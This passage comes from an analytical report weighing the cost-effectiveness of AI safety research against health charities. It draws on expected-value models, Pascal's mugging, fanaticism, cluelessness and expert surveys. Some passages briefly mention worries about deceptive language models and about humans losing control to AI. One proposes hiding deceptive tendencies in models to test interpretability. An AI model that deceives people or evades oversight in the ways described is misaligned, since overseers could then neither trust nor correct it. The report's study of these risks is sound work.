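Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom calculates that there could be 10^16 future lives, which he considers a conservative figure, if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. He also gives much larger figures for a future in which people settle space or live as computer simulations.

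With 10^16 lives at stake, the 0.04 percentage point cut in risk would save an expected 4 trillion lives, at about a fortieth of a cent each. To match the health charity's cost per life, $1 billion of research would need to reduce the risk by only about 1 in 35 billion. Even if critics cut every estimate of T and A a thousandfold, the research would still look like a very good bargain.

Some philosophers think these lives shouldn't count, because an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists doesn't lose anything. On that view, extinction is terrible because of what it does to people who are alive, and Bostrom's figure adds nothing to the case for preventing it. Others value future lives but think that people who already exist have a stronger claim to help.

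David Thorstad, another philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that people who think the risk of extinction is high should also expect humanity's future to be short, which leaves less to gain from preventing extinction now. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each century has the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

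v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At r = 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. Suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk, but later centuries remain as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, and the value of the future rises by fv, to v(1 − r + fr)/r. Removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) is therefore worth only one century, however high r is, because the survivors face the same danger in every later century.

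Surviving this century is worth much more if later ones are safer. If each later century has a risk s, survival is worth v/s, and reducing this century's risk by 0.04 points is worth 0.0004 × v/s. With Bostrom's billion lives per century, the results are:

| Extinction risk in each later century | Average number of centuries gained by surviving this one | Expected lives from a cut of 0.04 points |
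|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2 million |
| 1% | 100 | 40 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 400 million |
| None for a billion years | 10 million | 4 trillion |

(The first result is lower than the 3.3 million lives for people now alive only because Bostrom assumed a population of one billion.)

The "time of perils" hypothesis is the idea that humanity is in unusual danger now but will soon be very safe. Thorstad doubts the arguments for it, and he shows that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable only if the risk falls both soon and very far. AI safety offers a reason for hope that other causes lack, because a powerful AI that people could trust might also help them guard against pandemics and wars. This could plausibly reduce the risk to 1% or 0.1% a century, but nobody has good evidence for the near-perfect safety that Bostrom's trillions require. Counting future generations probably strengthens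 the case for safety research, perhaps a hundredfold, but the sizes of T and A still matter.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named his thought experiment Pascal's mugging after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven was reason enough to believe in God. A stranger stops you in the street and demands five dollars. If you refuse, he says, he will use magic powers to kill 10^16 people. You are almost certain he is lying, but you can't rule out his story, so you give it one chance in a trillion. Multiplying the two gives 10,000 expected deaths, which seems well worth five dollars to prevent. If you think his story is even less likely, he can threaten more people.

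Almost everyone agrees that you should keep your money, though they disagree about why. The case worries defenders of AI safety because some of them have used similar reasoning. In 2012 Karnofsky reported that the Singularity Institute's supporters often told him to fund it even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, because its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify the funding. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging and added that the institute's most prominent people, including Yudkowsky, also rejected the argument.

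In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky rejected arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts. He argued that, with so many powerful technologies on the way, anyone who finds that a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world should look for another with a larger chance of an equally large effect. He thought badly designed AI was quite likely to destroy humanity, so he saw no need to justify AI safety research this way.

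This reply is sound, but it addresses only the chance of disaster. A critic who agrees that disaster is likely may still think that a donation has almost no chance of preventing it. Paying someone to throw stones at an asteroid would be a waste of money even if the asteroid were certain to hit the Earth. To answer the charge of mugging, defenders also need to show that the research has a reasonable chance of working.

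### How far to trust a rough estimate

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky had objected to choosing projects by a formula full of guesses and treating the result as reliable. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you take the guess literally, you should leave the child and fund the research.

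BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, deals with the same problem by treating every beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores only 3.78, while one with a hundred scores 4.88. The ten imaginary reviews act as a "prior", meaning what a reasonable person would expect before seeing the evidence about a particular beer, and the prior matters less as evidence accumulates.

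Karnofsky proposed treating estimates of how much good a project does in the same way. Imagine that the true values of projects follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that the error in an estimate X follows a bell curve as well. Each curve has a variance, the square of its standard deviation, which measures how widely it spreads. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with new evidence, then gives

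adjusted value = X × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance).

Suppose the mugger makes a claim of size X, and let the prior have a standard deviation of 1. His claim is so poorly supported that the standard deviation of its error is also X, as large as the claim itself. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001, so larger threats deserve less attention. Karnofsky contrasted this with the usual way of being cautious, in which people assume a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless and multiply X by 0.0001. Under that method, a claim of 1 million would still be worth 100.

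The adjustment can be applied to safety research by using the number of lives saved per $1 million. At $300 a life, research saves about 3,320, and at $3,500, the health charity saves 286. Suppose that the error in the research figure is as large as the figure itself, with a standard deviation of 3,320, and that the health figure has a much smaller error of 100. Each row of this table uses a different prior:

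| Standard deviation of the prior | Safety research after adjustment | Health charity after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 27 lives | 257 lives |
| 1,000 | 276 lives | 283 lives |
| 3,000 | 1,492 lives | 285 lives |

Making the prior ten times wider raises the estimated value of safety research about 55 times but hardly changes the health estimate. Research is nearly ten times worse than the health charity in the first row and five times better in the last. Karnofsky and the defenders of speculative projects therefore disagree about how often a project turns out to be far better than the best ordinary charity, and the adjustment doesn't settle that.

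None of the three priors is very believable. With a standard deviation of 300, a project that really saved 3,320 lives would be 11 standard deviations from the average, which is practically impossible on a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 3,000, about one project in seven would be at least that good, and donors would have noticed. It seems more likely that most projects achieve little and a very few achieve hundreds of times more, a pattern that a bell curve represents poorly. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust rough estimates toward a prior, but objected that the bell curve was the wrong shape for cases like the mugger's. Karnofsky answered that most of his argument didn't depend on the shape.

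Ord also thought Karnofsky had conflated two ideas, since one can accept that the best choice has the highest expected value while denying that a crude formula reveals that value. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for GiveWell and now heads Anthropic, replied that the practical objection was just as important as a philosophical one. In his view, written calculations are rarely decisive because they leave out most of what people know. With dangers from future technology, he cared more about whether people understood them well enough to act, and in 2011 he thought most were too poorly understood and too far off.

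Experiments on real models have since helped AI pass Amodei's test to some extent. Karnofsky's formula gives more weight to estimates backed by this kind of evidence. In the middle row of the table, halving the error in the research estimate, without changing the estimate itself, raises its adjusted value from 276 lives to 884. Better measurements of how much research achieves would therefore strengthen the case more than larger estimates of how many people might live in the future.

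### Fanaticism and the cost of avoiding it

Some philosophers accept that tiny chances can matter more than anything else, a view called fanaticism in decision theory. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines a fanatic as someone who holds that for any finite good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some much larger good for which that probability is better than having the first good for certain. Harris's *Summary* of Hayden Wilkinson's defence of the view gives the example of a donor with £1,500. A charity that distributes mosquito nets would probably save a life with the money. Another hopes to simulate human brains so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic gives the money to the second charity if its expected value is high enough.

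Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it, though he doesn't deny that fanaticism looks absurd. People who reject it have to turn down trades that seem clearly good, and be either inconsistent about gambles with the same structure or absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their ranking of two options can also depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

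Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why it is so hard to avoid gambling on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. You accept. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of the previous chance, and you accept again. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely reduces your chance of getting it. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

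A theory of how to choose has to handle this sequence in one of three ways. If it recommends every trade and prefers the last ticket to the first, Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. If it rejects one of the trades, they call it timid, because it turns down an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning. The third way is to deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

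Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, which seems the most natural choice, has odd results. One way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit. On that view, if enough good things had already happened in distant galaxies to bring the universe close to its limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. It's hard to believe that the importance of helping the poor depends on what has happened in distant galaxies.

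Recklessness is hard to accept too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite good, however small, above every finite good that is certain. This is a problem for anyone who defends safety research by appealing to fanaticism. Preventing extinction may save a vast number of lives, but that number is finite, so a fanatic should prefer a preacher's promise of eternal bliss if there is even the slightest chance that it is true.

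The arguments for fanaticism are also disputed. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds that neither the argument from distant events nor a related argument of Wilkinson's is persuasive as it stands, because the general principles behind them are inconsistent with fanaticism. Weaker versions of those principles may still support it.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes the simpler solution of treating very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. He argues that people who always maximise expected value will sometimes needlessly face a high probability of ending up poor and close to death. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the same rule in 1714. It deals easily with the mugger and the last of the devil's tickets, and most people probably follow it in everyday life.

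If we ignore tiny probabilities, it is hard to decide what counts as one possibility. Beckstead and Thomas consider an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could turn out in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If you ignore every one of them, you will see no reason to want the ten years. They describe a better version of the rule that ignores only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, except to break ties. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version, including this one, leads either to verdicts much like those of fanaticism or to circular preferences.

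Nobody has a theory of tiny probabilities that avoids every absurd result. This matters less for AI safety than it may seem, because the chances in these examples are far smaller than in most arguments about research. A cut of 0.04 percentage points is a chance of 1 in 2,500. The devil's last ticket is more than a hundred million billion times less likely to work.

### One researcher or the whole field

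A person who joins a large field has a much smaller chance of deciding the outcome. In the invented example where each doubling of the field adds three percentage points to T, the first person to join a field of 1,024 adds about 0.004 points. With A at 20% and 20% of cases open, that person lowers the risk of extinction by about 1 in 600,000. If 1,024 people join, doubling the field, together they lower the risk by 0.12 points, or about 1 in 830.

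Someone who ignores small probabilities will therefore get different answers depending on whether they consider one person or the whole group. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within a day. By that standard, each of the 1,024 people should stay at home, but a foundation should pay to hire them all. If they all stay at home, the world loses about 10 million expected lives.

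Much work that nobody considers absurd gives each contributor only a small chance of making a difference. GiveWell's figures are $6 per mosquito net and $5,500 per life saved, which gives a single net roughly a 1 in 900 chance of preventing a death. Buying one net is still reasonable, because it contributes to a programme that distributes millions and certainly saves lives. Each voter in a large election has only a tiny chance of deciding the result, but it would be strange to tell everyone not to vote.

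As with the nets, individual contributions to safety research add up, so dismissing each one separately is a mistake. But different nets protect different children, so the results become more predictable as the number of nets grows. Safety researchers are all trying to prevent the same disaster, and they will largely succeed or fail together. Even with 1,024 extra people, there is still a 99.88% chance that their work makes no difference to whether humanity survives. A donor who would rather save a few hundred people for certain than take a small chance of saving billions may reasonably prefer nets. This is ordinary risk aversion and doesn't require treating any probability as zero.

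The good that one more researcher does depends on that person's marginal effect, but the whole field's chance of success determines whether the work resembles Pascal's mugging. With T at 30%, A at 20% and 20% of cases open, the field has a 1.2% chance of preventing extinction, if T would have been close to zero without it. People buy insurance against less likely events, and a 1.2% chance of saving 8.3 billion people equals about 100 million lives saved in expectation.

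Discounting tiny probabilities would not rule out a chance of this size, whether or not we count future generations. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen similarly argues that the distant future can still matter most to people who discount small probabilities enough to resist Pascal's mugging.

Considering everyone's efforts together would not justify the research if the whole field had only a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The field would then save, in expectation, about eight of the people now alive, at a cost of billions of dollars. Defenders could justify that expense only by multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of future lives, which is the kind of argument Yudkowsky refused to make.

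## Deciding when the chances themselves cannot be trusted

Whether safety research resembles Pascal's mugging depends on the whole field's chance of success. Many of the people who have thought hardest about that chance work in the field. They may be right, but there are good reasons not to accept their estimates uncritically.

Safety researchers who hope to prevent a catastrophe get almost no feedback on whether their work helps, whereas a doctor can find out within months that a drug is useless. As Garfinkel pointed out in his 2018 talk, the distant future hasn't happened yet. He didn't expect critics to make up for the lack of feedback, because sceptical AI researchers rarely read the arguments closely enough to explain what was wrong with them, and other sceptics might keep quiet for fear of sounding ignorant. Experiments on real models now give researchers some feedback, but nobody can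 see whether a method has made a catastrophe less likely.

The people who join a field are also a biased sample. Suppose more work would add one point to T, and 1,000 people make honest estimates that spread evenly between zero and two points. If only those who estimate more than 1.5 points join, the average estimate inside the field will be 1.75. People also leave when they stop thinking the work matters. Garriga-Alonso left out of optimism, and someone who decided that alignment was impossible would have as good a reason to leave. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. People in the field are therefore more likely than others to say that safety research is worthwhile, which makes their opinion weaker evidence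 that it is.

Many safety researchers work for the companies whose systems they study. Nanda was speaking in a series of filmed interviews with current and former employees of the leading labs. When the conversation turned to marketing, his colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious, because a lab pays her. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, summarises interviews with 17 safety experts, three of whom thought the field was too close to the companies. Employees may want their own company to reach AGI first, and their contracts limit what they can say about it, in some cases for life. This bias is hard to correct for because it could work in either direction. An employee might play down the danger to protect sales, or exaggerate it because a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one.

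### Changing reasons and easy problems

Garfinkel suggested a warning sign he called "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, the interest may not come from those reasons. He compared this drift to a car's check-engine light.

The main worries about AI have changed over time. Early writers worried about a single machine that would suddenly surpass all others and pursue a badly chosen goal. Later ones worried about deceptive language models, or about people gradually losing influence to machines that obey their operators. But the evidence has changed too. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers FAR AI interviewed, defended MIRI's early theoretical work on the grounds that nobody then had capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Once such models existed, he thought the best work was all experimental.

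One way to tell honest revision from drift is to see whether people become less confident when they lose a reason for their view. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and half of that comes from the possibility of a sudden leap in capability. If they stop believing in the leap, their estimate should fall to about 10%, unless they have found a new argument that makes up the difference. If it is still 20% after three such changes, it was probably never based on those arguments. Some researchers pass this test, including Dalrymple, who sharply cut his estimate of the chance of extinction, and Garriga-Alonso, who changed jobs. The test works better on individuals than on a field, because new believers replace the people who leave, so a field can look stubborn even if everyone in it responds to evidence.

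John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was harsher in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), comparing most of his colleagues to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months working on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a technique in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though it is very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

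This process can reshape a field quickly without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers choose hard problems, and 70% of them give up each year, compared with 10% of those working on easier problems. After three years, about 58 people will still be working on the easier problems and probably no more than one on the hard ones.

Wentworth thinks people also avoid the central difficulty. A newcomer glimpses it, sees no way to begin, goes back to something easier and then finds a justification. Wentworth sees a similar bias in companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race consults two safety thinkers, one whose views rule out racing and one whose views might just permit it, and adopts the second thinker's views as the company's official position.

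A reviewer on the forum where the post appeared replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, and objected to his "armchair psychologizing". The objection to the psychology is fair, because researchers can't refute the charge if every reason they give counts as a rationalisation. Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob is more convincing because it doesn't require guessing anyone's motives, but he concedes that it is compatible with the easy problems being the right ones. Two of FAR AI's interviewees openly defended streetlighting. They thought researchers should concentrate on the possibility that human-level AI will come from today's kind of model, even if that isn't the likeliest route, because it is the only kind anyone can study.

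The joke about looking for keys under the streetlight also assumes that the light stays where it is, whereas solving one scientific problem often makes the next one easier to see. Another reader accepted that alignment researchers would eventually succeed this way, but thought it would take far too long. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers illustrate both positions, because they made rapid progress, but only on failures that people could already measure, which excluded supervising systems smarter than people. Wentworth's criticism is strongest against researchers who can't explain how their results would help people supervise such systems.

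### What the surveys measured

Surveys of people in the field reflect these biases, and their questions often don't measure what a donor needs to know. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Among the 44 people who replied, the median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from almost zero to almost 100%.

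Some respondents gave a higher figure for the second question because of what this report calls adoption failure. One wrote that the people who build AGI might not follow the research even if it solved the technical problems. Another, who answered 20% and 90%, considered technical research necessary but far from sufficient.

In the first question, Bensinger asked people to compare the real future with one in which civilisation made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before AGI arrived. The median answer of 20% is therefore closer to an upper limit on what research could achieve than to the effect of hiring another hundred people. Bensinger, himself an insider, had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give an answer above 10% to the first question. Among respondents from those organisations who worked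 on technical safety or strategy, 11 of the 19 (58%) did.

Between March 2023 and February 2024, FAR AI asked interviewees to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. Eight named technical solutions, seven regulation, and six the spread of warnings and safer habits among AI developers. Interpretability was the most popular line of research, with six supporters and two opponents. Hubinger found it hard to imagine success without it, except by luck. Ajeya Cotra thought that tests of a model's outward behaviour could provide up to 85% of what was needed, while interpretability had "no traction". All the interviewees already took existential risk somewhat seriously, and none were from MIRI.

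Many of the people FAR AI asked thought it unhelpful to estimate the chance of disaster. According to the write-up, what matters is that the chance isn't zero. A nonzero chance is too low a standard for deciding what to fund, because a danger can be real even if no one can reduce it.

These interviews and Bensinger's survey are now mostly of historical interest, since they came before the experiments and incidents of the past two years. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys a much broader population, so its results depend less on who chooses safety as a career. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the group's latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people it had invited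 by mistake. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

AI Impacts warns that even experts may be inaccurate about a risk with no precedent, and another of its results shows how unstable such forecasts can be. Respondents expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when people could automate every *occupation*, the answer was 2098. The difference between the two questions hardly justifies a 56-year gap.

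The estimates of risk also don't measure how much safety work achieves. In the 2023 round, about 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did. This is good evidence that concern extends well beyond the safety field, but respondents can want more safety research without knowing how much it would help.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, addressed more directly how much protection helps. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective precautions, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The panel therefore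 expected precautions to reduce the danger considerably but not remove it. These figures can't serve as estimates of T, because the panel counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe and the precautions need not come from technical research.

Some experts decline to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors answered 60–80%, others thought the risk low, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it. In IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, calls a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade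 a reasonable estimate but adds that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

### Using a range of probabilities

You might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to a tennis player you have never heard of winning a match, but you would have much less reason to trust the second figure. Decision theorists speak of deep uncertainty when nobody can justify a particular probability. One way to handle it is to consider every probability the evidence allows and see which choices look good across all of them.

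Take a donor with $1 billion, enough for the health charity in the earlier comparison to save about 286,000 people. Suppose the donor thinks that research would cut extinction risk by somewhere between 0.0004 and 0.04 percentage points, and can't justify any narrower range. Counting only people now alive, research would save between about 33,000 and 3.3 million lives in expectation. The answer now depends on the rule the donor follows:

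| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with the better lowest estimate | 33,000 lives from research, 286,000 from the charity | Health charity |
| Keep the largest possible regret small | Research could turn out worse by 253,000 lives, the charity by 3 million | Research |
| Reject an option only if another is better at every estimate (the maximality rule) | Neither option is better at every estimate | Either |

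The first rule is too cautious for most new research, because someone can nearly always defend an estimate close to zero. The second is attractive here, but an option's regret depends on the alternatives, so adding a third project can reverse the ranking of the first two. The maximality rule best reflects the donor's ignorance, but it gives the least guidance. Under all three, someone must still decide which estimates are reasonable enough to include, so people who disagree about tractability will disagree about that too.

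### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks how far this ignorance extends. If you help someone across the road, you slightly change who meets whom that day, and over the centuries this may change which people are born. One of them could be a tyrant. Greaves thinks you can ignore this possibility, because you have no more reason to expect a tyrant from helping than from walking past. She calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness.

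Complex cluelessness is more troubling. It arises when there are definite reasons to expect an action to have better long-term effects than the alternative, and others to expect worse, with no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria may make a future population larger, or smaller if parents then choose to have fewer children. A larger population may be good or bad for later generations. These effects could matter more than the lives saved, and they don't obviously cancel out.

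In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. He concludes that we may be unable to say the nets are the better choice if we care about all the consequences of our donations, represent our ignorance by a set of probabilities and follow the maximality rule. The two charities aren't equally good, since a small bonus to either one would then make it the better choice. Here, even a few more saved lives on one side would make no difference, because the uncertainty about the distant future is so much larger.

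His argument does little to justify rejecting safety research for its unpredictable effects and supporting health charities instead, because health charities have unpredictable effects too. If the argument works, neither option ranks above the other. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the maximality rule, or to give more weight to the effects they can foresee.

Christian Tarsney examines a different worry in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), namely that our influence on the future fades. Suppose an action raises the chance that humanity survives by p, and survival is worth v a year. Later events may wipe out the difference. Another disaster could kill the survivors, or a new civilisation could have arisen even if humanity had died out. If such events happen at a rate r per year, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). Adding up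 all future years gives an expected value of

p × v ÷ r.

If the rate r is 1% a year, the benefit lasts 100 years on average, and if it is 0.01%, 10,000 years. This is close to Thorstad's result for later centuries. However, Tarsney assumes that if people settle space, value grows roughly with the cube of time. The total is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes survival 10,000 times more valuable. Even a small chance that r is very low can therefore account for most of the expected value. Tarsney finds that long-term projects are usually the better choice if we only maximise expected value, but that on some views of the future this is only because of tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

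A safety method can also lose its value before the dangerous systems arrive. If there is a 20% chance each year that developers switch to a design it doesn't work on, it has a 51% chance of still being useful after three years and an 11% chance after ten. Reading a model's chain of thought already looks less dependable than it did in 2025. Fading influence is a reason to value research less, especially if the dangerous systems are far away, but it doesn't make the research harmful. Tarsney's model therefore can't settle cases of complex cluelessness, where it is unclear whether the effect is good or bad.

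### Does trying to plan help?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, thinks this kind of doubt can go too far. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagined two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated board game that neither has seen. Team A spends an hour studying the rulebook and practising scenarios, while Team B throws the rulebook away and watches television. Byrnes would bet on Team A, even though it has had no feedback and some of its ideas may turn out badly.

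Nearly everyone would too, and the example does refute the claim that people can't prepare without feedback. But Team A has a complete rulebook and a clear definition of winning, and safety researchers have neither. Team A also gives up only an hour of television to study, while a safety researcher could be doing other useful work. And Team A keeps its ideas to itself. If it published them, a third, more reckless team could use them to play faster. The person Byrnes was arguing with had a similar worry about publication, but accepted that private thinking was mostly harmless.

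Byrnes then argued, more convincingly, that some projects would help on some reasonable views and do harm on none, while others would help on some views and do harm on others. His example of the first kind was working out what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped a single bit in an AI's memory. He thought most technical safety work was of this kind, whereas his critic put almost all of it in the second. They can test this disagreement by examining one project at a time. Byrnes added that a firefighter doesn't stop hosing a burning wall because something unexpected might happen when the wall gets wet. Under Greaves's distinction, a vague fear that anything could happen is only simple cluelessness, so a critic who claims more than that has to describe a particular harm.

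Muehlhauser had defended the Singularity Institute in 2012, but when he later worked on grants, he found each AI project he investigated as a way of improving the distant future nearly as likely to do harm as good. Byrnes suspected that this was truer of governance projects than of technical research. Muehlhauser mostly supported efforts to build knowledge and train people, which might be useful whichever projects later proved best.

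### Buying information and keeping options open

A donor who can't estimate the value of research may still be able to estimate the value of finding out. Suppose, in the earlier example, that research would save either 33,000 lives or 3.3 million, and that a study could reveal which before the donor spends the $1 billion. The study is valuable if it changes the decision. At the health charity's price of $3,500 a life, it would be worth:

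| Chance that the high estimate is right | Choice without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Health charity | $11 million |
| 1% | Health charity | $106 million |
| 5% | Health charity | $531 million |
| 50% | Research | $442 million |

So someone who has no idea whether the chance is 1% or 50% can still conclude that a decisive study would be worth more than $100 million. No real study would be decisive, and none can show directly whether research will prevent extinction, but researchers can measure some of the things T depends on. They could plant errors to test the reviewers of automated research. They could also hide a deceptive tendency in several models and see whether interpretability finds it more often than tests of the models' behavior do, which would bear on the disagreement between Hubinger and Cotra. A donor could pay for these trials first and decide on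 larger grants when the results come in, but the trials are worth paying for only if their results could change the donor's grants.

Waiting for better information is risky if the means to act on it take years to build. Experienced researchers can switch to a new kind of AI system much faster than a funder can train new researchers, so supporting them now keeps an option open. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly for this reason, despite doubting its agenda. Ben Cottier, another of FAR AI's interviewees, favoured buying time because he wasn't optimistic about finding good alignment strategies and wanted people to be able to try enough of them. But some research closes options, because nobody can withdraw a technique after publishing it. A researcher who is unsure whether a technique is dangerous therefore has a good reason to wait before publishing it.

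Spreading money across approaches protects against being wrong about the future. Suppose one approach works only if advanced systems resemble today's models and another works only if they don't. As in the earlier invented example, each doubling of the number of people on an approach adds three points to its chance of success. If 1,024 people all work on the first approach, the chance of success is 30% if advanced systems resemble today's models and zero if they don't. Splitting the people equally makes it 27% in either case. For a similar reason, Delaney and colleagues recommend that outside funders make different bets from the companies. They expected companies to have little incentive to do much more work on deliberately flawed models, interactions between AI systems, or systems designed to be safe from the start.

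Some work is useful on its own under many assumptions. Five of FAR AI's interviewees wanted thorough safety tests, which companies can use voluntarily and governments can require, so the tests don't depend on one route to adoption. Richard Ngo preferred basic science because he considered it "almost axiomatic that understanding things helps". Cotra compared AI developers to people driving in fog across ground with piles of gold, scattered spikes and a cliff at the far end. Clearing the fog lets them drive faster toward the gold, but she would still clear it because they are already heading for the spikes and the cliff. Her argument holds if the drivers want to avoid the cliff and can turn. If competition keeps them from turning, clearing the fog may only get them to the cliff sooner.

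### When higher stakes help

The $1 billion example also shows when large stakes make up for deep uncertainty. Counting future generations might plausibly multiply the value of preventing extinction by a hundred, from 8.3 billion lives to the equivalent of 830 billion. The last two rows of this table allow for the possibility that research increases the risk by as much as it might reduce it:

| Effect of research on extinction risk | Lives at stake | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
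|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 0.0004 to 0.04 points | 8.3 billion | 33,000 saved | 3.3 million saved |
| Cuts it by 0.0004 to 0.04 points | 830 billion | 3.3 million saved | 332 million saved |
| Anything from a rise of 0.04 points to a cut of 0.04 | 8.3 billion | 3.3 million lost | 3.3 million saved |
| Anything from a rise of 0.04 points to a cut of 0.04 | 830 billion | 332 million lost | 332 million saved |

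The health charity still saves 286,000 people, if we set aside its effects on the distant future. In the first row, the donor can't rank the two options. In the second, research is better at every estimate, so the donor can choose it without knowing which estimate is right. Defenders who appeal to the stakes have a good argument in this second case, where everyone agrees that the research helps at least a little and disagrees only about how much.

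In the last two rows, larger stakes don't help, because they multiply the possible harm and the possible benefit by the same factor of 100 without helping the donor predict which will occur. Even a range that starts at exactly zero is a problem, because its lowest estimate stays at zero however many future lives are at stake. A defender then needs evidence that a particular project is unlikely to backfire, which a larger estimate of the future population can't provide.

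## Checking whether the research could do harm

A project can be more likely to help than to harm and still be a bad idea. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.02 points. On average it raises the risk by 0.002 points, an expected loss of about 166,000 lives, counting only people now alive. Higher stakes would only increase this loss, so the project's defenders have to show that the harm is smaller or less likely than it seems.

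### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety work in general does harm, though they accept that AI threatens humanity's existence. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk, a safety device, to help her climb higher. Without it she will break a few bones, but with it she will fall from a height that could kill her, so you shouldn't give it to her.

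Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the outcome to be.
3. You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
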